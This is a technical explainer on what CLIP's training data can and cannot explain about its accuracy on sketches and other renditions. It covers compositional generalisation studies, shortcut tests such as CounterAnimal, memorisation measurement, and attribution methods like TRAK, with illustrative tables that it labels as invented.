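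Results from fine-tuned models also suggest that similarity to the training data only partly explains CLIP's accuracy. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on some styles and tested it on others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and its correct label before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. But alignment is nearly the same as CLIP's original score for the correct label, so this result mostly shows that fine-tuning preserves what CLIP had already learned. It doesn't show which training pairs CLIP learned the match between image and label from.

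### Combining known objects with known styles

Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise a new combination of an object and a style that the model learned separately. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tests this ability with much smaller training sets whose contents the researchers could control.

They started with captioned photographs from ImageNet and DomainNet, and added DomainNet images in other styles. They chose 15 classes, including banana, penguin and saxophone, and tested CLIP only on images of these classes in one style, though CLIP still had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, averaged over three training runs. Quickdraw images are very simple doodles.

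| Added to the photographs | Sketches | Clip art | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 19.5 | 20.3 | 0.8 |
| all classes in the four other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 4.8 |
| the other 330 classes in the tested style | 19.2 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| both of these | 28.1 | 27.6 | 1.7 |
| both, and the 15 classes in the tested style | 44.3 | 36.6 | 51.5 |

Training on other styles helped CLIP recognize sketches, and clip art and paintings helped most. Surprisingly, adding sketches of the other 330 classes made no difference. The researchers suspected that CLIP had learned to associate sketches with those 330 classes, since every sketch in training belonged to one of them, and so rarely chose any of the 15 classes it had never seen as sketches.

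To test this, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that weren't among the 345 options. Accuracy rose to 27.1% without the other styles and 36.9% with them. The rise to 36.9% closes 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone (19.5%) and training on sketches of the tested classes (44.3%). Drawings of unrelated things can therefore help CLIP recognise a drawing of a banana, at least when they don't create this shortcut.

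The same researchers suggest that compositional generalisation could be the main reason CLIP stayed accurate after the matched pruning, but they say this needs more analysis. However, the pruned LAION set probably still has many drawings of the tested classes that fall below the similarity thresholds, and CLIP could be learning directly from those. A better test would remove every rendition of the tested classes from LAION and keep all other renditions. The researchers lacked the computing power for an experiment of that size, but they say LAION-Natural would be a suitable starting point.

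The results may also depend on the model. Adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.6% to 31.8% in one set of runs with a ResNet-50 image encoder, but only from 5.9% to 8.2% with a small vision transformer. With larger collections of captioned web images, the training data again includes images in the test set's style. A model trained on one of these collections, CC12M, scored 48.3% on sketches before the researchers added any, because CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images.

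CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of Quickdraw doodles when it had trained on doodles of the same class, but only 1.7% when it hadn't. Its intermediate layers represented doodles differently from other images of the same objects. It had apparently learned to recognise doodles separately from other images, so what it learned from photographs didn't help it classify doodles.

Recent theoretical work describes what successful combination would require. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that, under idealised conditions, an image's embedding must be a sum of separate parts, such as

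$$z(\text{retriever},\text{sketch}) = u_{\text{retriever}} + u_{\text{sketch}}$$

Replacing a photograph with a sketch then moves the embedding by the same amount in the same direction for every object. That direction must also be at right angles to the directions that separate objects, so that changing the style doesn't affect which class fits best. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and other image encoders only partly have this structure, and that encoders with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

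Earlier experiments by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh suggest how a model acquires such a structure. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), they varied the amount of data and the range of combinations separately, and found that a wider range helped while more data alone did not. This fits the LAION-Natural result, where even training on 57 million photographs didn't make up for the missing renditions.

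### Pairs of objects

Studies of object combinations have produced conflicting results on how well CLIP combines separate concepts. Wiedemer and colleagues found that the geometric mean of individual objects' frequencies predicts CLIP's performance on new combinations. If one object appears in a million training pairs and another in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, so a single rare object lowers the prediction a lot. CLIP found images from their captions about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones.

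Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the combination itself matters. They measured how often two words share a caption in LAION-400M, relative to what chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "broom" appears in one caption in 10,000 and "witch" in one in 5,000. By chance, they would appear together in 8 of 400 million captions. If they actually appear together in 800, the ratio is 100, and the PMI (pointwise mutual information), which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6. Dividing by the separate frequencies prevents a pair from scoring high just because its words are common.

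Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Generated images of unusual pairs might be lower in quality, so Qu and Xie also pasted small images of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The accuracy gap on these edited photographs was 10 points. Using a much larger CLIP model reduced the gap on generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

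The tests differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues call a combination of objects new if no training sample contains all of them together, so a picture of a dog, a sofa and a trumpet could count as new even if CLIP had seen thousands of dogs on sofas. They also count an answer as correct if the right image is among the top ten. In Qu and Xie's tests, CLIP has to name one of two objects, with the other as a distractor. CLIP probably learns objects separately enough to handle many new scenes, but still does better with familiar pairs.

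Neither study covers style. Wiedemer and colleagues say their method can't reliably detect style in images, although they expect similar results for some other kinds of combination.

### How often a concept appears

Udandarao and colleagues found a link between accuracy on a concept and the number of training pairs about it. The link remained after they applied a limited control for similar images. They also found it in models trained on 30 million generated images with generated captions, where the mix of concepts is very different from the web's.

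Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts in their list, such as wormsnakes and eggnog. Half of these concepts had fewer than 100 matching pairs in LAION-400M. To reduce the risk of copies of training images, they downloaded only images dated after January 2023. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on this test than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for more capable models. Rare concepts are often hard to tell apart, and many of these are bird species or aircraft types, so rarity may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

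Concept frequency can't explain the LAION-Natural result by itself. The LAION-Natural model was trained on enough retrievers and teapots to recognise them in photographs, but it did badly on drawings of them. The counts by Udandarao and colleagues combine photographs and renditions, so a concept with 10,000 pairs might have 5,000 drawings or none. Counting each class in each style would show whether accuracy on sketches follows the number of sketches of that class, the number of sketches in general, or the number of pairs of any kind. The style classifiers and the concept tagger needed for this already exist.

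### Tests in styles the web lacks

Outsiders cannot filter a model's training images when the developer keeps them private. They can instead design a test in a style that rarely appears on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C* by distorting photographs from ImageNet-Val in six artificial ways. For example, they cut some into bent vertical strips and rebuilt others as mosaics of unrelated pictures with similar colours.

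To check that the distortions were unusual, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in an encoder's features. They compared LAION with their test and with ImageNet-C, an older test that uses blur, noise and other common defects. The distance from LAION was about 70 for their test and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their claim that their images are further from the training data than ImageNet-C's, but LAION could still contain similar distortions.

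The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human volunteers on these images. Models can evidently do well on a style without training examples of it, at least for distorted photographs and 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Many of the models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which gave them extra training on the kind of photograph that was distorted to make the test images.

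## Tracing one prediction to its nearest training pairs

To investigate why CLIP labelled a drawing "bald eagle", an auditor can look up the training pairs closest to the drawing and read their captions. Retraining can explain a score averaged over thousands of images, but it is far too slow for a single prediction. The closest pairs often suggest a plausible explanation, though proving it takes separate tests.

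### The procedure

1. Embed the test image and retrieve its nearest training images, perhaps 500 of them, with their captions.
2. Merge copies of the same picture into one entry, and note how many copies there were.
3. Take the $k$ nearest distinct pictures and mark whether each one's captions name the true class, the predicted class, both or neither.
4. Embed the prompts for the two classes and retrieve the training images nearest to each prompt.
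5. Search the captions for the two class names and read a random sample of the matches.

The second step keeps one popular picture from filling the list. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also took this step before displaying the six nearest neighbours of a test image. The number of copies is still worth recording because it affects how often the model trained on the picture.

For the third step, the auditor should decide beforehand which words count as naming a class. "Golden" might count for a golden retriever, but "puppy" probably shouldn't. Ideally, the person marking the captions doesn't know which class CLIP predicted.

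The last two steps are necessary because CLIP's prediction depends on the class prompts as well as the image. A search from the image alone can't reveal that CLIP has learned the wrong meaning of a class name. The auditor should compare ranks within each search, because similarities from the two kinds of search aren't comparable. An image might have a similarity of 0.85 to another image of the same thing but only 0.3 to a prompt that describes it perfectly.

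### How many neighbours, and which encoder

One neighbour is enough to find a copy, but measuring what share of captions name a class takes more. With six neighbours, a single caption changes that share by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 20. A very large $k$ brings in pictures that hardly resemble the test image. Twenty distinct pictures is a reasonable start, and the auditor can repeat the count with 10 and 50 to check the diagnosis, which is weak if it changes with $k$.

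Searching with the audited model's own image encoder shows which training images the model treats as similar to the test image, but the results reflect the model's mistakes. If the model confuses polar bears with white dogs, the search may return white dogs for a picture of a polar bear, even when the training data has a nearly identical picture of a bear. An independent encoder such as DINOv2 might find that picture.

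It makes sense to search with both CLIP's own image encoder and an independent one. If only the independent encoder finds close pictures of the right class, the training data had relevant examples, but CLIP represents the test image differently from them. If neither encoder finds any, the training data more likely lacked relevant examples.

As in a search for copies, the auditor can use LAION's published embeddings to shortlist images and then rerank them with each of the two encoders. Here the shortlist is about 1,000 images.

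### An invented misclassification

Suppose the test image is a sketch of a kite, the bird of prey, in flight. CLIP gives it a similarity of 0.29 to "a photo of a bald eagle" and 0.25 to "a photo of a kite", and so chooses the eagle. The table shows its 12 nearest training images, which are copies of seven distinct pictures. (The numbers and captions are all invented, and a real search should use more neighbours.)

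| Training picture | Copies | Similarity | Caption | Class named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle with spread wings | 5 | 0.88 | "bald eagle tattoo design" | predicted |
| Pencil drawing of a kite | 1 | 0.87 | "Red kite, graphite on paper" | true |
| Engraving of a hawk | 2 | 0.85 | "vintage bird engraving" | neither |
| Kite with a forked tail | 1 | 0.84 | "red kite study" | true |
| Eagle's head and wings | 1 | 0.83 | "bald eagle logo" | predicted |
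| Gliding bird | 1 | 0.82 | "IMG_2207" | neither |
| Ink drawing of a kite | 1 | 0.81 | "Milvus milvus" | true |

Including duplicates, six of the 12 images support the predicted class, "bald eagle", and three support the true class, "kite". Five of the six "bald eagle" images are the same tattoo design. Among the distinct pictures, three support "kite" and two support "bald eagle", so the counts without duplicates don't seem to explain the error. One of the three "kite" images is captioned only with the bird's Latin name, so a search for the word "kite" would have missed it.

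The training data evidently included drawings of this bird with its name. The auditor next searches for the training images nearest to the prompts. The top 20 for "a photo of a bald eagle" all show bald eagles, while the top 20 for "a photo of a kite" all show toys on strings. In a random sample of 100 captions containing "kite", 93 are about toys or kitesurfing and only four are about birds.

This suggests that the problem is the class name. The auditor can test that without retraining by changing the prompt to "a photo of a red kite, a bird of prey". If the prompt's similarity to the sketch rises from 0.25 to 0.31, CLIP gets the answer right, and the auditor can attribute the error to a misleading prompt rather than a lack of suitable drawings. If the similarity stays at 0.25, the auditor needs another explanation, such as CLIP being unable to tell the two birds apart.

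It would also help to repeat the search with a few kite sketches that CLIP classified correctly using the original prompt. If their neighbours and captions look the same as this sketch's, then this sketch's neighbours and captions don't explain why CLIP got it wrong.

### Errors that come from class names

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched LAION's captions for class names. They asked a language model for synonyms of each class name, found every caption containing one of them, and used a second language model to discard captions that meant something else. For "tiger", it discarded captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. LAION-400M's captions take up about 60 GB, compared with roughly 10 TB for the images, and a program could search all the captions in an hour.

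Some class names are much rarer in LAION than their synonyms. "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine", the name that ImageNet uses. When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym, a CLIP model's accuracy on a test of flower species rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. The model hadn't changed, so the errors this fixed came from the names in the prompts. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 63.6%, perhaps because OpenAI had already improved the class names by hand.

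Better class names can't make up for a lack of training pairs. CLIP's accuracy is below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake, which is one of the rarest in LAION. The model that Parashar and colleagues tested was 9.6 points less accurate on the rarest fifth of ImageNet classes than on the rest, and changing the names only reduced this difference to 9.2 points.

Searching captions misses night snake pictures whose captions don't name the species, and Parashar and colleagues couldn't measure how many relevant captions their method missed. They did check the captions it kept, using 32 training pairs per class, and adjusted the class definitions until more than 85% of the captions were relevant.

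An error can also come from the list of classes CLIP chooses from. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes OpenAI's experiment in which CLIP classified photographs of faces using a list that included crime-related and non-human classes. CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine in one of those classes. Adding "child" to the list reduced this to 4.3%. Reading training captions would not have revealed this cause, so it is worth checking the class list before searching for training pairs.

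### Copies with helpful and unhelpful captions

CLIP would classify many test images correctly even without a copy in its training data, so finding a copy whose caption names the class doesn't show that the copy caused the correct prediction. CLIP gets 69% of the test sketches with the closest training images right, compared with 49% of all sketches. If the sketches with copies are otherwise typical, CLIP would have classified about 49 of every 100 correctly without the copies, instead of 69. The copies would then explain about three in ten of the correct answers, or fewer if the copied sketches are easier than average.

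If the copy's caption is only a file name, CLIP probably learned the class from other pairs, which the auditor should look for further down the list.

A caption can also name the wrong thing. Suppose a photograph of a laptop on a café table appears in the training data with the caption "the best espresso in Lisbon", and CLIP labels the test copy "espresso". The caption may well have caused the mistake, because it contains the same wrong label. If CLIP had chosen "desk", the caption would explain little. In ImageNet's own training set, exact copies of test images nearly always have a conflicting label, so a copy can contribute to a wrong answer as well as a right one.

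### When there is no close neighbour

OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits and found almost none. CLIP classified 88.4% of the digits correctly, while a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of MNIST's training images reached 92.5%. The lack of similar images in CLIP's training data is a likely reason such a large model did so poorly.

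But guessing would give only about 10%, so CLIP must have learned a lot about digits from images that don't look much like MNIST. Printed numbers, signs and screenshots are plausible sources. The pruning experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues fit this explanation, because removing the images least like ImageNet's test sets often made CLIP worse at reading digits. A missing neighbour can help explain why a model is less accurate than it could be, but it doesn't imply that the model will get a particular image wrong.

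To judge whether a test image lacks a close neighbour, the auditor has to compare its highest similarity score with those of other images in the test set. Most sketches in ImageNet-Sketch have a neighbour in LAION-400M with a similarity of around 0.8, so a sketch whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.45 is unusual. Before concluding that it has no close neighbour, the auditor should search with a second encoder and rule out a faulty index or dead links.

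If CLIP correctly classifies an image that has no close neighbour in the training data, it has probably combined things it learned from many different pairs. A short list of training pairs is unlikely to explain the prediction, and showing the five nearest could mislead readers.

### Neighbours that share only the background

Sometimes the nearest training images share the test image's background or style but not its object. For example, the nearest images to a photograph of a polar bear on a lawn might mostly show white dogs on lawns. If CLIP classifies the bear as a dog, it may have used the grass as a shortcut, a feature that often appears with a class in training but doesn't define it.

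Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their similarity analysis to two datasets that researchers often use to study shortcuts. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The team divided its images by background (7,051 on land and 4,737 on water) and, separately, by whether the background suits the bird (8,052 where it does and 3,736 where it doesn't). CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which they divided by whether the person wears glasses and, separately, by whether the person wears a hat.

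In each case they used one part of the dataset, such as the faces with glasses, as a test set and measured how similar its images were to those in LAION-400M and in the other part. The two sets of similarities had different distributions. As on the ImageNet-based tests, CLIP was more accurate on images with closer neighbours in LAION.

These results don't show that CLIP used a shortcut. A bird on water might be close to a LAION image because both show the same species or a lake, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish the two. In CelebA, the task was to classify people as male or female, so the correlation doesn't show whether glasses or hats affected the answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't retrain CLIP for these tests. A useful next step would be to record the background of each neighbour and check whether CLIP makes more mistakes when most backgrounds suggest the wrong bird.

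*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) has more direct evidence about Waterbirds. OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Because the birds are the same and only the backgrounds differ, the backgrounds must have affected the predictions. These results don't identify the training pairs from which CLIP learned the association.

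### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in natural photographs. They collected recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For each animal, they kept the background on which the model did best (the easy group) and the one on which it did worst (the hard group) if its accuracy on the two differed by more than 5 points. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

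The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for four ViT-B/32 models.

| Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (used to choose the groups) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
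| OpenAI's data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |

The 30-point difference is probably an overestimate. Wang and colleagues chose the groups using that model's own accuracy, so some photographs are in the hard group partly because this model happened to get them wrong. The 24-point difference for the other two CLIP models is a better estimate. The ImageNet-trained model also loses 15 points, which suggests that many of the hard photographs are difficult for reasons unrelated to CLIP's training data. For example, a vulture may be harder to see in a tree than in the sky.

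Two later papers make a similar objection. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the accuracy gaps on CounterAnimal. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) adds that comparing accuracy on the two groups doesn't separate reliance on backgrounds from confusion between similar classes. CLIP might mistake one species for another whatever the background.

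Class names could contribute too. ImageNet's name for the polar bear is "ice bear", and Wang and colleagues used ImageNet's class names in their prompts. If the prompt was "a photo of an ice bear", a snowy background would match it better than grass, even if CLIP had learned nothing unusual about where polar bears live. Repeating the test with "polar bear" would show how much the name matters.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect shortcuts. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version of CLIP in which each training image has one feature for the object and one for the background. They proved that if the background is prominent enough and almost always appears with the same caption, the model learns to match the background to the caption. It then makes many errors when the object appears on a different background.

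Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that mention the background help CLIP separate it from the object. They fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, each usually shown on its own background colour. Captions that named both the object and the colour made CLIP hardly any more robust to changed colours than ordinary fine-tuning on class labels did. An auditor who finds neighbours with captions such as "a polar bear in the snow" therefore shouldn't rule out that CLIP uses the snow to recognise the bear.

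### Masking the object or the background

The auditor can test for a shortcut by editing the test image and repeating the prediction and the search. One edit replaces the background with plain grey. Another removes the object and fills the gap with more background. The table shows invented results for a polar bear on grass that CLIP labelled "Great Pyrenees", a large white dog. A positive score means the image is more similar to the dog prompt than to the bear prompt.

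| Version | Dog score minus bear score | 20 nearest distinct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.02 | 11 white dogs on grass, 6 sheep, 3 polar bears |
| Bear on grey | -0.04 | 15 polar bears, 5 white dogs |
| Grass only | +0.03 | 14 lawns and fields, 6 dogs on grass |

CLIP labels the bear correctly when the grass is removed, and it scores "dog" above "bear" on the grass alone, so the background probably caused the error. The captions of the white dogs are then worth reading, because those pairs may have taught CLIP to associate grass with dogs. If CLIP had still chosen "dog" when the bear was on grey, the error would have come from confusing the two animals. Accuracy on CounterAnimal can't distinguish between these two causes.

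Masked images can mislead in other ways. A bear-shaped grey patch still shows the bear's outline, so it is better to fill the gap with realistic grass or cover it with a rectangle. An object on plain grey looks like a product photograph or clip art, so its nearest neighbours may be images of that kind. Pasting the bear onto several backgrounds avoids relying on one unusual edit. Covering an area of the same size that is unrelated to either class shows how much the score changes from editing alone.

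### Testing whether CLIP memorised one training image

Suppose the auditor masks a black swan in a picture of a lake, and the nearest images still show black swans. CLIP may have learned from many pictures that black swans go with water, or, if this picture was in the training data, it may have memorised that the picture contained a black swan. Finding the picture in the training data doesn't show which of these happened.

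*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) studied this problem in models trained only on images, by testing whether a crop from the edge of a training image was enough to identify the object in that image. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the idea to CLIP in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*. They tested whether CLIP can use a training image's caption to recover objects that the caption doesn't mention.

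They drew two separate random sets of training pairs, $A$ and $B$, and trained one CLIP model on each. They also set aside a public collection of images that was in neither set. For a training pair from $A$, both models embed the caption and retrieve the public images closest to it. An object detector then lists the objects in the retrieved images and in the original training image. For each model, precision and recall are

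$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{objects in both}}{\text{objects in the retrieved images}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{objects in both}}{\text{objects in the training image}}$$

with each kind of object counted once.

Suppose the training image is captioned "Sunday morning at ours" and shows a table, a window, a dog and a guitar. The images that model $A$ retrieves contain a table, a dog, a guitar, a chair and a cup, so its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. Model $B$'s images contain a table, a window, a chair, a cup and a bed, so its precision is 2/5 and its recall is 2/4.

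Model $B$ makes the test valid because it was trained on the same kind of data but not on this image. Its score shows how many objects a model can get right from general patterns in how Sunday mornings look. Without this comparison, an auditor would count the table as memorised. Only model $A$'s advantage over model $B$ is evidence of memorisation, and for one image that advantage may be due to chance.

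Jayaraman and colleagues therefore also combined the results for many training pairs. Their population precision gap is

$$\mathrm{PPG} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs where } A \text{ is more precise}\} - \#\{\text{pairs where } B \text{ is more precise}\}}{\#\{\text{pairs in } A\}}$$

If model $A$ is more precise on 35% of the pairs and model $B$ on 26%, the gap is 9 percentage points. With no memorisation, each model should be more precise about equally often, so the gap should be close to zero.

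For models trained on 10 million pairs, mostly from a filtered version of LAION, the gap was 9.1% for precision and 9.2% for recall. Memorisation varied across training pairs, and on those whose captions had the closest public images, model $A$'s precision and recall could exceed model $B$'s by more than 0.3. Overall memorisation fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Hiding a random 30% of each caption's tokens (words or parts of words) during training reduced the precision gap to 3.4% and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

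These models made 200 passes over their training data, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP for 32. Jayaraman and colleagues found less memorisation with fewer passes, so a model trained on all of LAION-400M would probably memorise less of a typical pair. Pictures with many copies could be an exception.

As *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out, the test also covers only objects, so it ignores visual patterns and the arrangement of things in an image. It requires a public collection similar to the training data as well. The first limitation is serious for an audit of ImageNet-Sketch, because a sketch often shows a single object that its caption already names. The test would then have no other object to recover, even if CLIP had memorised the whole drawing.

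Most auditors have a finished model but no second one trained on comparable data. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues developed simpler ways to estimate what a model could infer from general patterns in the data, so they could measure memorisation in existing models without retraining. They found that open-source models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data.

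Even a clear positive result is only evidence about the training image and doesn't explain a test prediction. CLIP might have memorised that a guitar stood beside the dog and still have learned to recognise dogs from thousands of other pictures.

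## Checking whether the nearest training pairs caused the prediction

The nearest training pairs explain a prediction only if CLIP would have scored the test image differently without them. Similarity is a weak guide to whether it would have. In an experiment on CLIP models trained on a small dataset, removing the nearest neighbours of an image and its caption weakened the match between that image and caption, but less than a third as much as removing the same number of pairs chosen by an influence estimate.

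### What similarity leaves out

Suppose an auditor wants to explain the margin by which "dog" beat "cat" for a test sketch. The influence of a group $G$ of training pairs on that margin is

$$I(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(t;\mathcal{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(t;\mathcal{D}\setminus G)\big]$$

where $f(t;\mathcal{D})$ is the margin that a model trained on $\mathcal{D}$ gives to test image $t$, and $\mathcal{D}\setminus G$ is the training data without the group. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over several training runs, because two runs on the same data give slightly different models. A positive influence means that the pairs raised the margin. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* uses a similar definition for image generators: the most influential images are those without which a retrained model would fail to reproduce an output. Searching for them directly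 would mean retraining over and over, which the paper considers infeasible.

A training pair's similarity to a test image doesn't show whether training on that pair raised or lowered the correct label's score. For example, a drawing of a hawk captioned "hawk" may closely resemble a test sketch of a kite (the bird), but training on it may make CLIP more likely to label the sketch "hawk" instead of "kite".

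An image search also ignores the caption, which largely determines what CLIP learns from a picture.

The third difference comes from CLIP's loss, which also uses each pair's image and caption as wrong matches for the other pairs in its batch. If a photograph captioned "kite on the beach" is in the same batch as a drawing of the bird, the loss pushes the drawing away from that caption. Many such photographs could weaken the link between drawings of the bird and the word "kite", but a search for images like the sketch would not find those photographs.

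For any two pairs, this effect depends mostly on chance. With 33,600 pairs in a batch and 200 million in the training set, two pairs have about a 0.5% chance of landing in the same batch at least once in 32 passes over the data. But if the training set has 100,000 pairs showing toy kites, nearly every batch will contain some.

### Pairs that can replace one another

A pair can have almost no influence by itself even if CLIP learned everything it knows about a subject from pairs like it. Suppose 50 drawings of retrievers are equally useful for recognising a test sketch, and the margin depends on the number $n$ of them in the training data:

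$$m(n) = 0.01\,\ln(1+n) - 0.02$$

The formula is invented, but the logarithm resembles the way CLIP's accuracy rises with the number of training pairs about a concept.

| Pairs removed | Pairs left | Margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.0193 | – |
| 1 | 49 | 0.0191 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.0171 | 0.0022 |
| 50 | 0 | -0.0200 | 0.0393 |

Removing 10 of the 50 pairs produces only 6% of the effect of removing all 50, because CLIP still learns nearly the same thing from the other 40. An auditor who removed only the 10 nearest neighbours might conclude that drawings of retrievers hardly matter, even though removing all 50 would make the prediction wrong.

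Fifty single influences of 0.0002 add up to 0.01, about a quarter of the fall when all 50 pairs are removed together. Most influence methods add up scores this way, so they tend to underestimate the effect of large groups of interchangeable pairs. It is therefore best to remove such a group as a whole, including every copy of each picture.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Retraining without each pair in turn would take hundreds of millions of training runs, so influence methods estimate each pair's effect from a few trained models. They use the gradient of a score, which lists how much the score would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. If training on a pair moves the weights in a direction that raises the test image's score, the pair probably helped produce the prediction.

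*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network's scores as a linear function of its weights near their final values. This turns the problem into logistic regression, for which there is already a good formula for the effect of removing one training example.

To apply this to CLIP, they need a single number for how well the model matches image $i$ with its caption. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the image picks its own caption from the batch, and $p_2$ the probability that the caption picks its own image. They use

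$$f_i = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.8, this is $\log 9 + \log 4$, or about 3.6. In terms of the similarities $s_{ij}$ in CLIP's loss, it works out to

$$f_i = -\log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau} - \log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(s_{ji}-s_{ii})/\tau}$$

so the wrong captions and images in the batch affect the number too. The method then has five steps:

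1. Train several CLIP models, each on a different random part of the training data.
2. For each model, compute the gradient of $f$ for the target pair and for every training pair.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand, while roughly preserving how well any two gradients agree.
4. Compute a score for each training pair from the shortened gradients.
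5. Average over the models and, optionally, set the smallest scores to zero.

For one model, the score of training pair $i$ for target $t$ is

$$\tau_i(t) = \phi(t)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi(t)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients, and $\Phi$ is a table of the shortened gradients of all the training pairs. The last factor is small for a training pair that the model already matches confidently.

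The matrix in the middle reduces the weight of directions in which many training pairs push. Suppose each gradient has two numbers. The target's is (2, 1), pair A's is (2, 0) and pair B's is (0, 2). Without the matrix, we multiply the matching numbers and add the products, which gives 4 for A and 2 for B. If the training pairs push four times as much in the first direction as in the second, the matrix divides the first product by 4, which gives 1 for A and 2 for B. Removing A matters less because many other pairs push in the same direction.

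To explain a classification, an auditor could replace the target's $f$ with the margin between two class prompts. The calculation for the training pairs stays the same.

TracIn, an older gradient method, measures how closely the gradients of the target and the training pair align at several points during training, then adds up the results. It doesn't include the correction for redundancy.

Park and colleagues tested whether such scores predict the results of real retraining. They trained five image classifiers on each of 100 random halves of a dataset. They then predicted each test image's score by adding up the influence scores of the training images in that half, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, TRAK's correlation was 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with saved copies from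 only five training runs. A correlation of 0.355 was very good for a method that uses this much computation, but a TRAK ranking is still only a rough estimate of what retraining would show.

### Removing pairs from MS COCO

The most direct evidence on CLIP comes from the same paper. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. They made 100 passes over the data with batches of 600 pairs. To compute the TRAK scores, they used 100 models and reduced each gradient to 20,000 numbers.

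They then chose 100 random image-caption pairs from the validation set as targets. For each target, they removed the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained CLIP from scratch ten times, and measured how far the similarity between the target's image and caption fell. They repeated this with the pairs that TracIn scored highest and with the target's nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. With separate retraining for each target, this comes to about 3,000 models for each number of pairs removed.

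| How the 400 removed pairs were chosen | Average fall in the target's image-caption similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space | 0.11 |
| TracIn | no significant fall |

For these falls, Park and colleagues divided each cosine similarity by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarities in the dataset. A fall of 0.36 is therefore about a third of that range, and 0.11 is about a ninth.

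The 400 pairs were less than 0.5% of the training set. The published comparison doesn't include removing random pairs, but the TracIn result partly makes up for this by showing that removing 400 pairs doesn't necessarily have a clear effect. The neighbours therefore probably had some influence, but much less than the pairs TRAK found.

The neighbour search in this experiment also used more information than an image-only search, because it averaged image similarity with caption similarity. Searching by image alone might have done worse.

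Two of the targets show how the rankings differ. For one, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear. TRAK gave it a negative score, so training on it probably worsened the match between the target's image and caption. The other target showed giraffes, but its caption mentioned only "a couple of animals". Its nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, while the pairs that TRAK ranked as most helpful had that phrase in their captions and didn't always show a giraffe.

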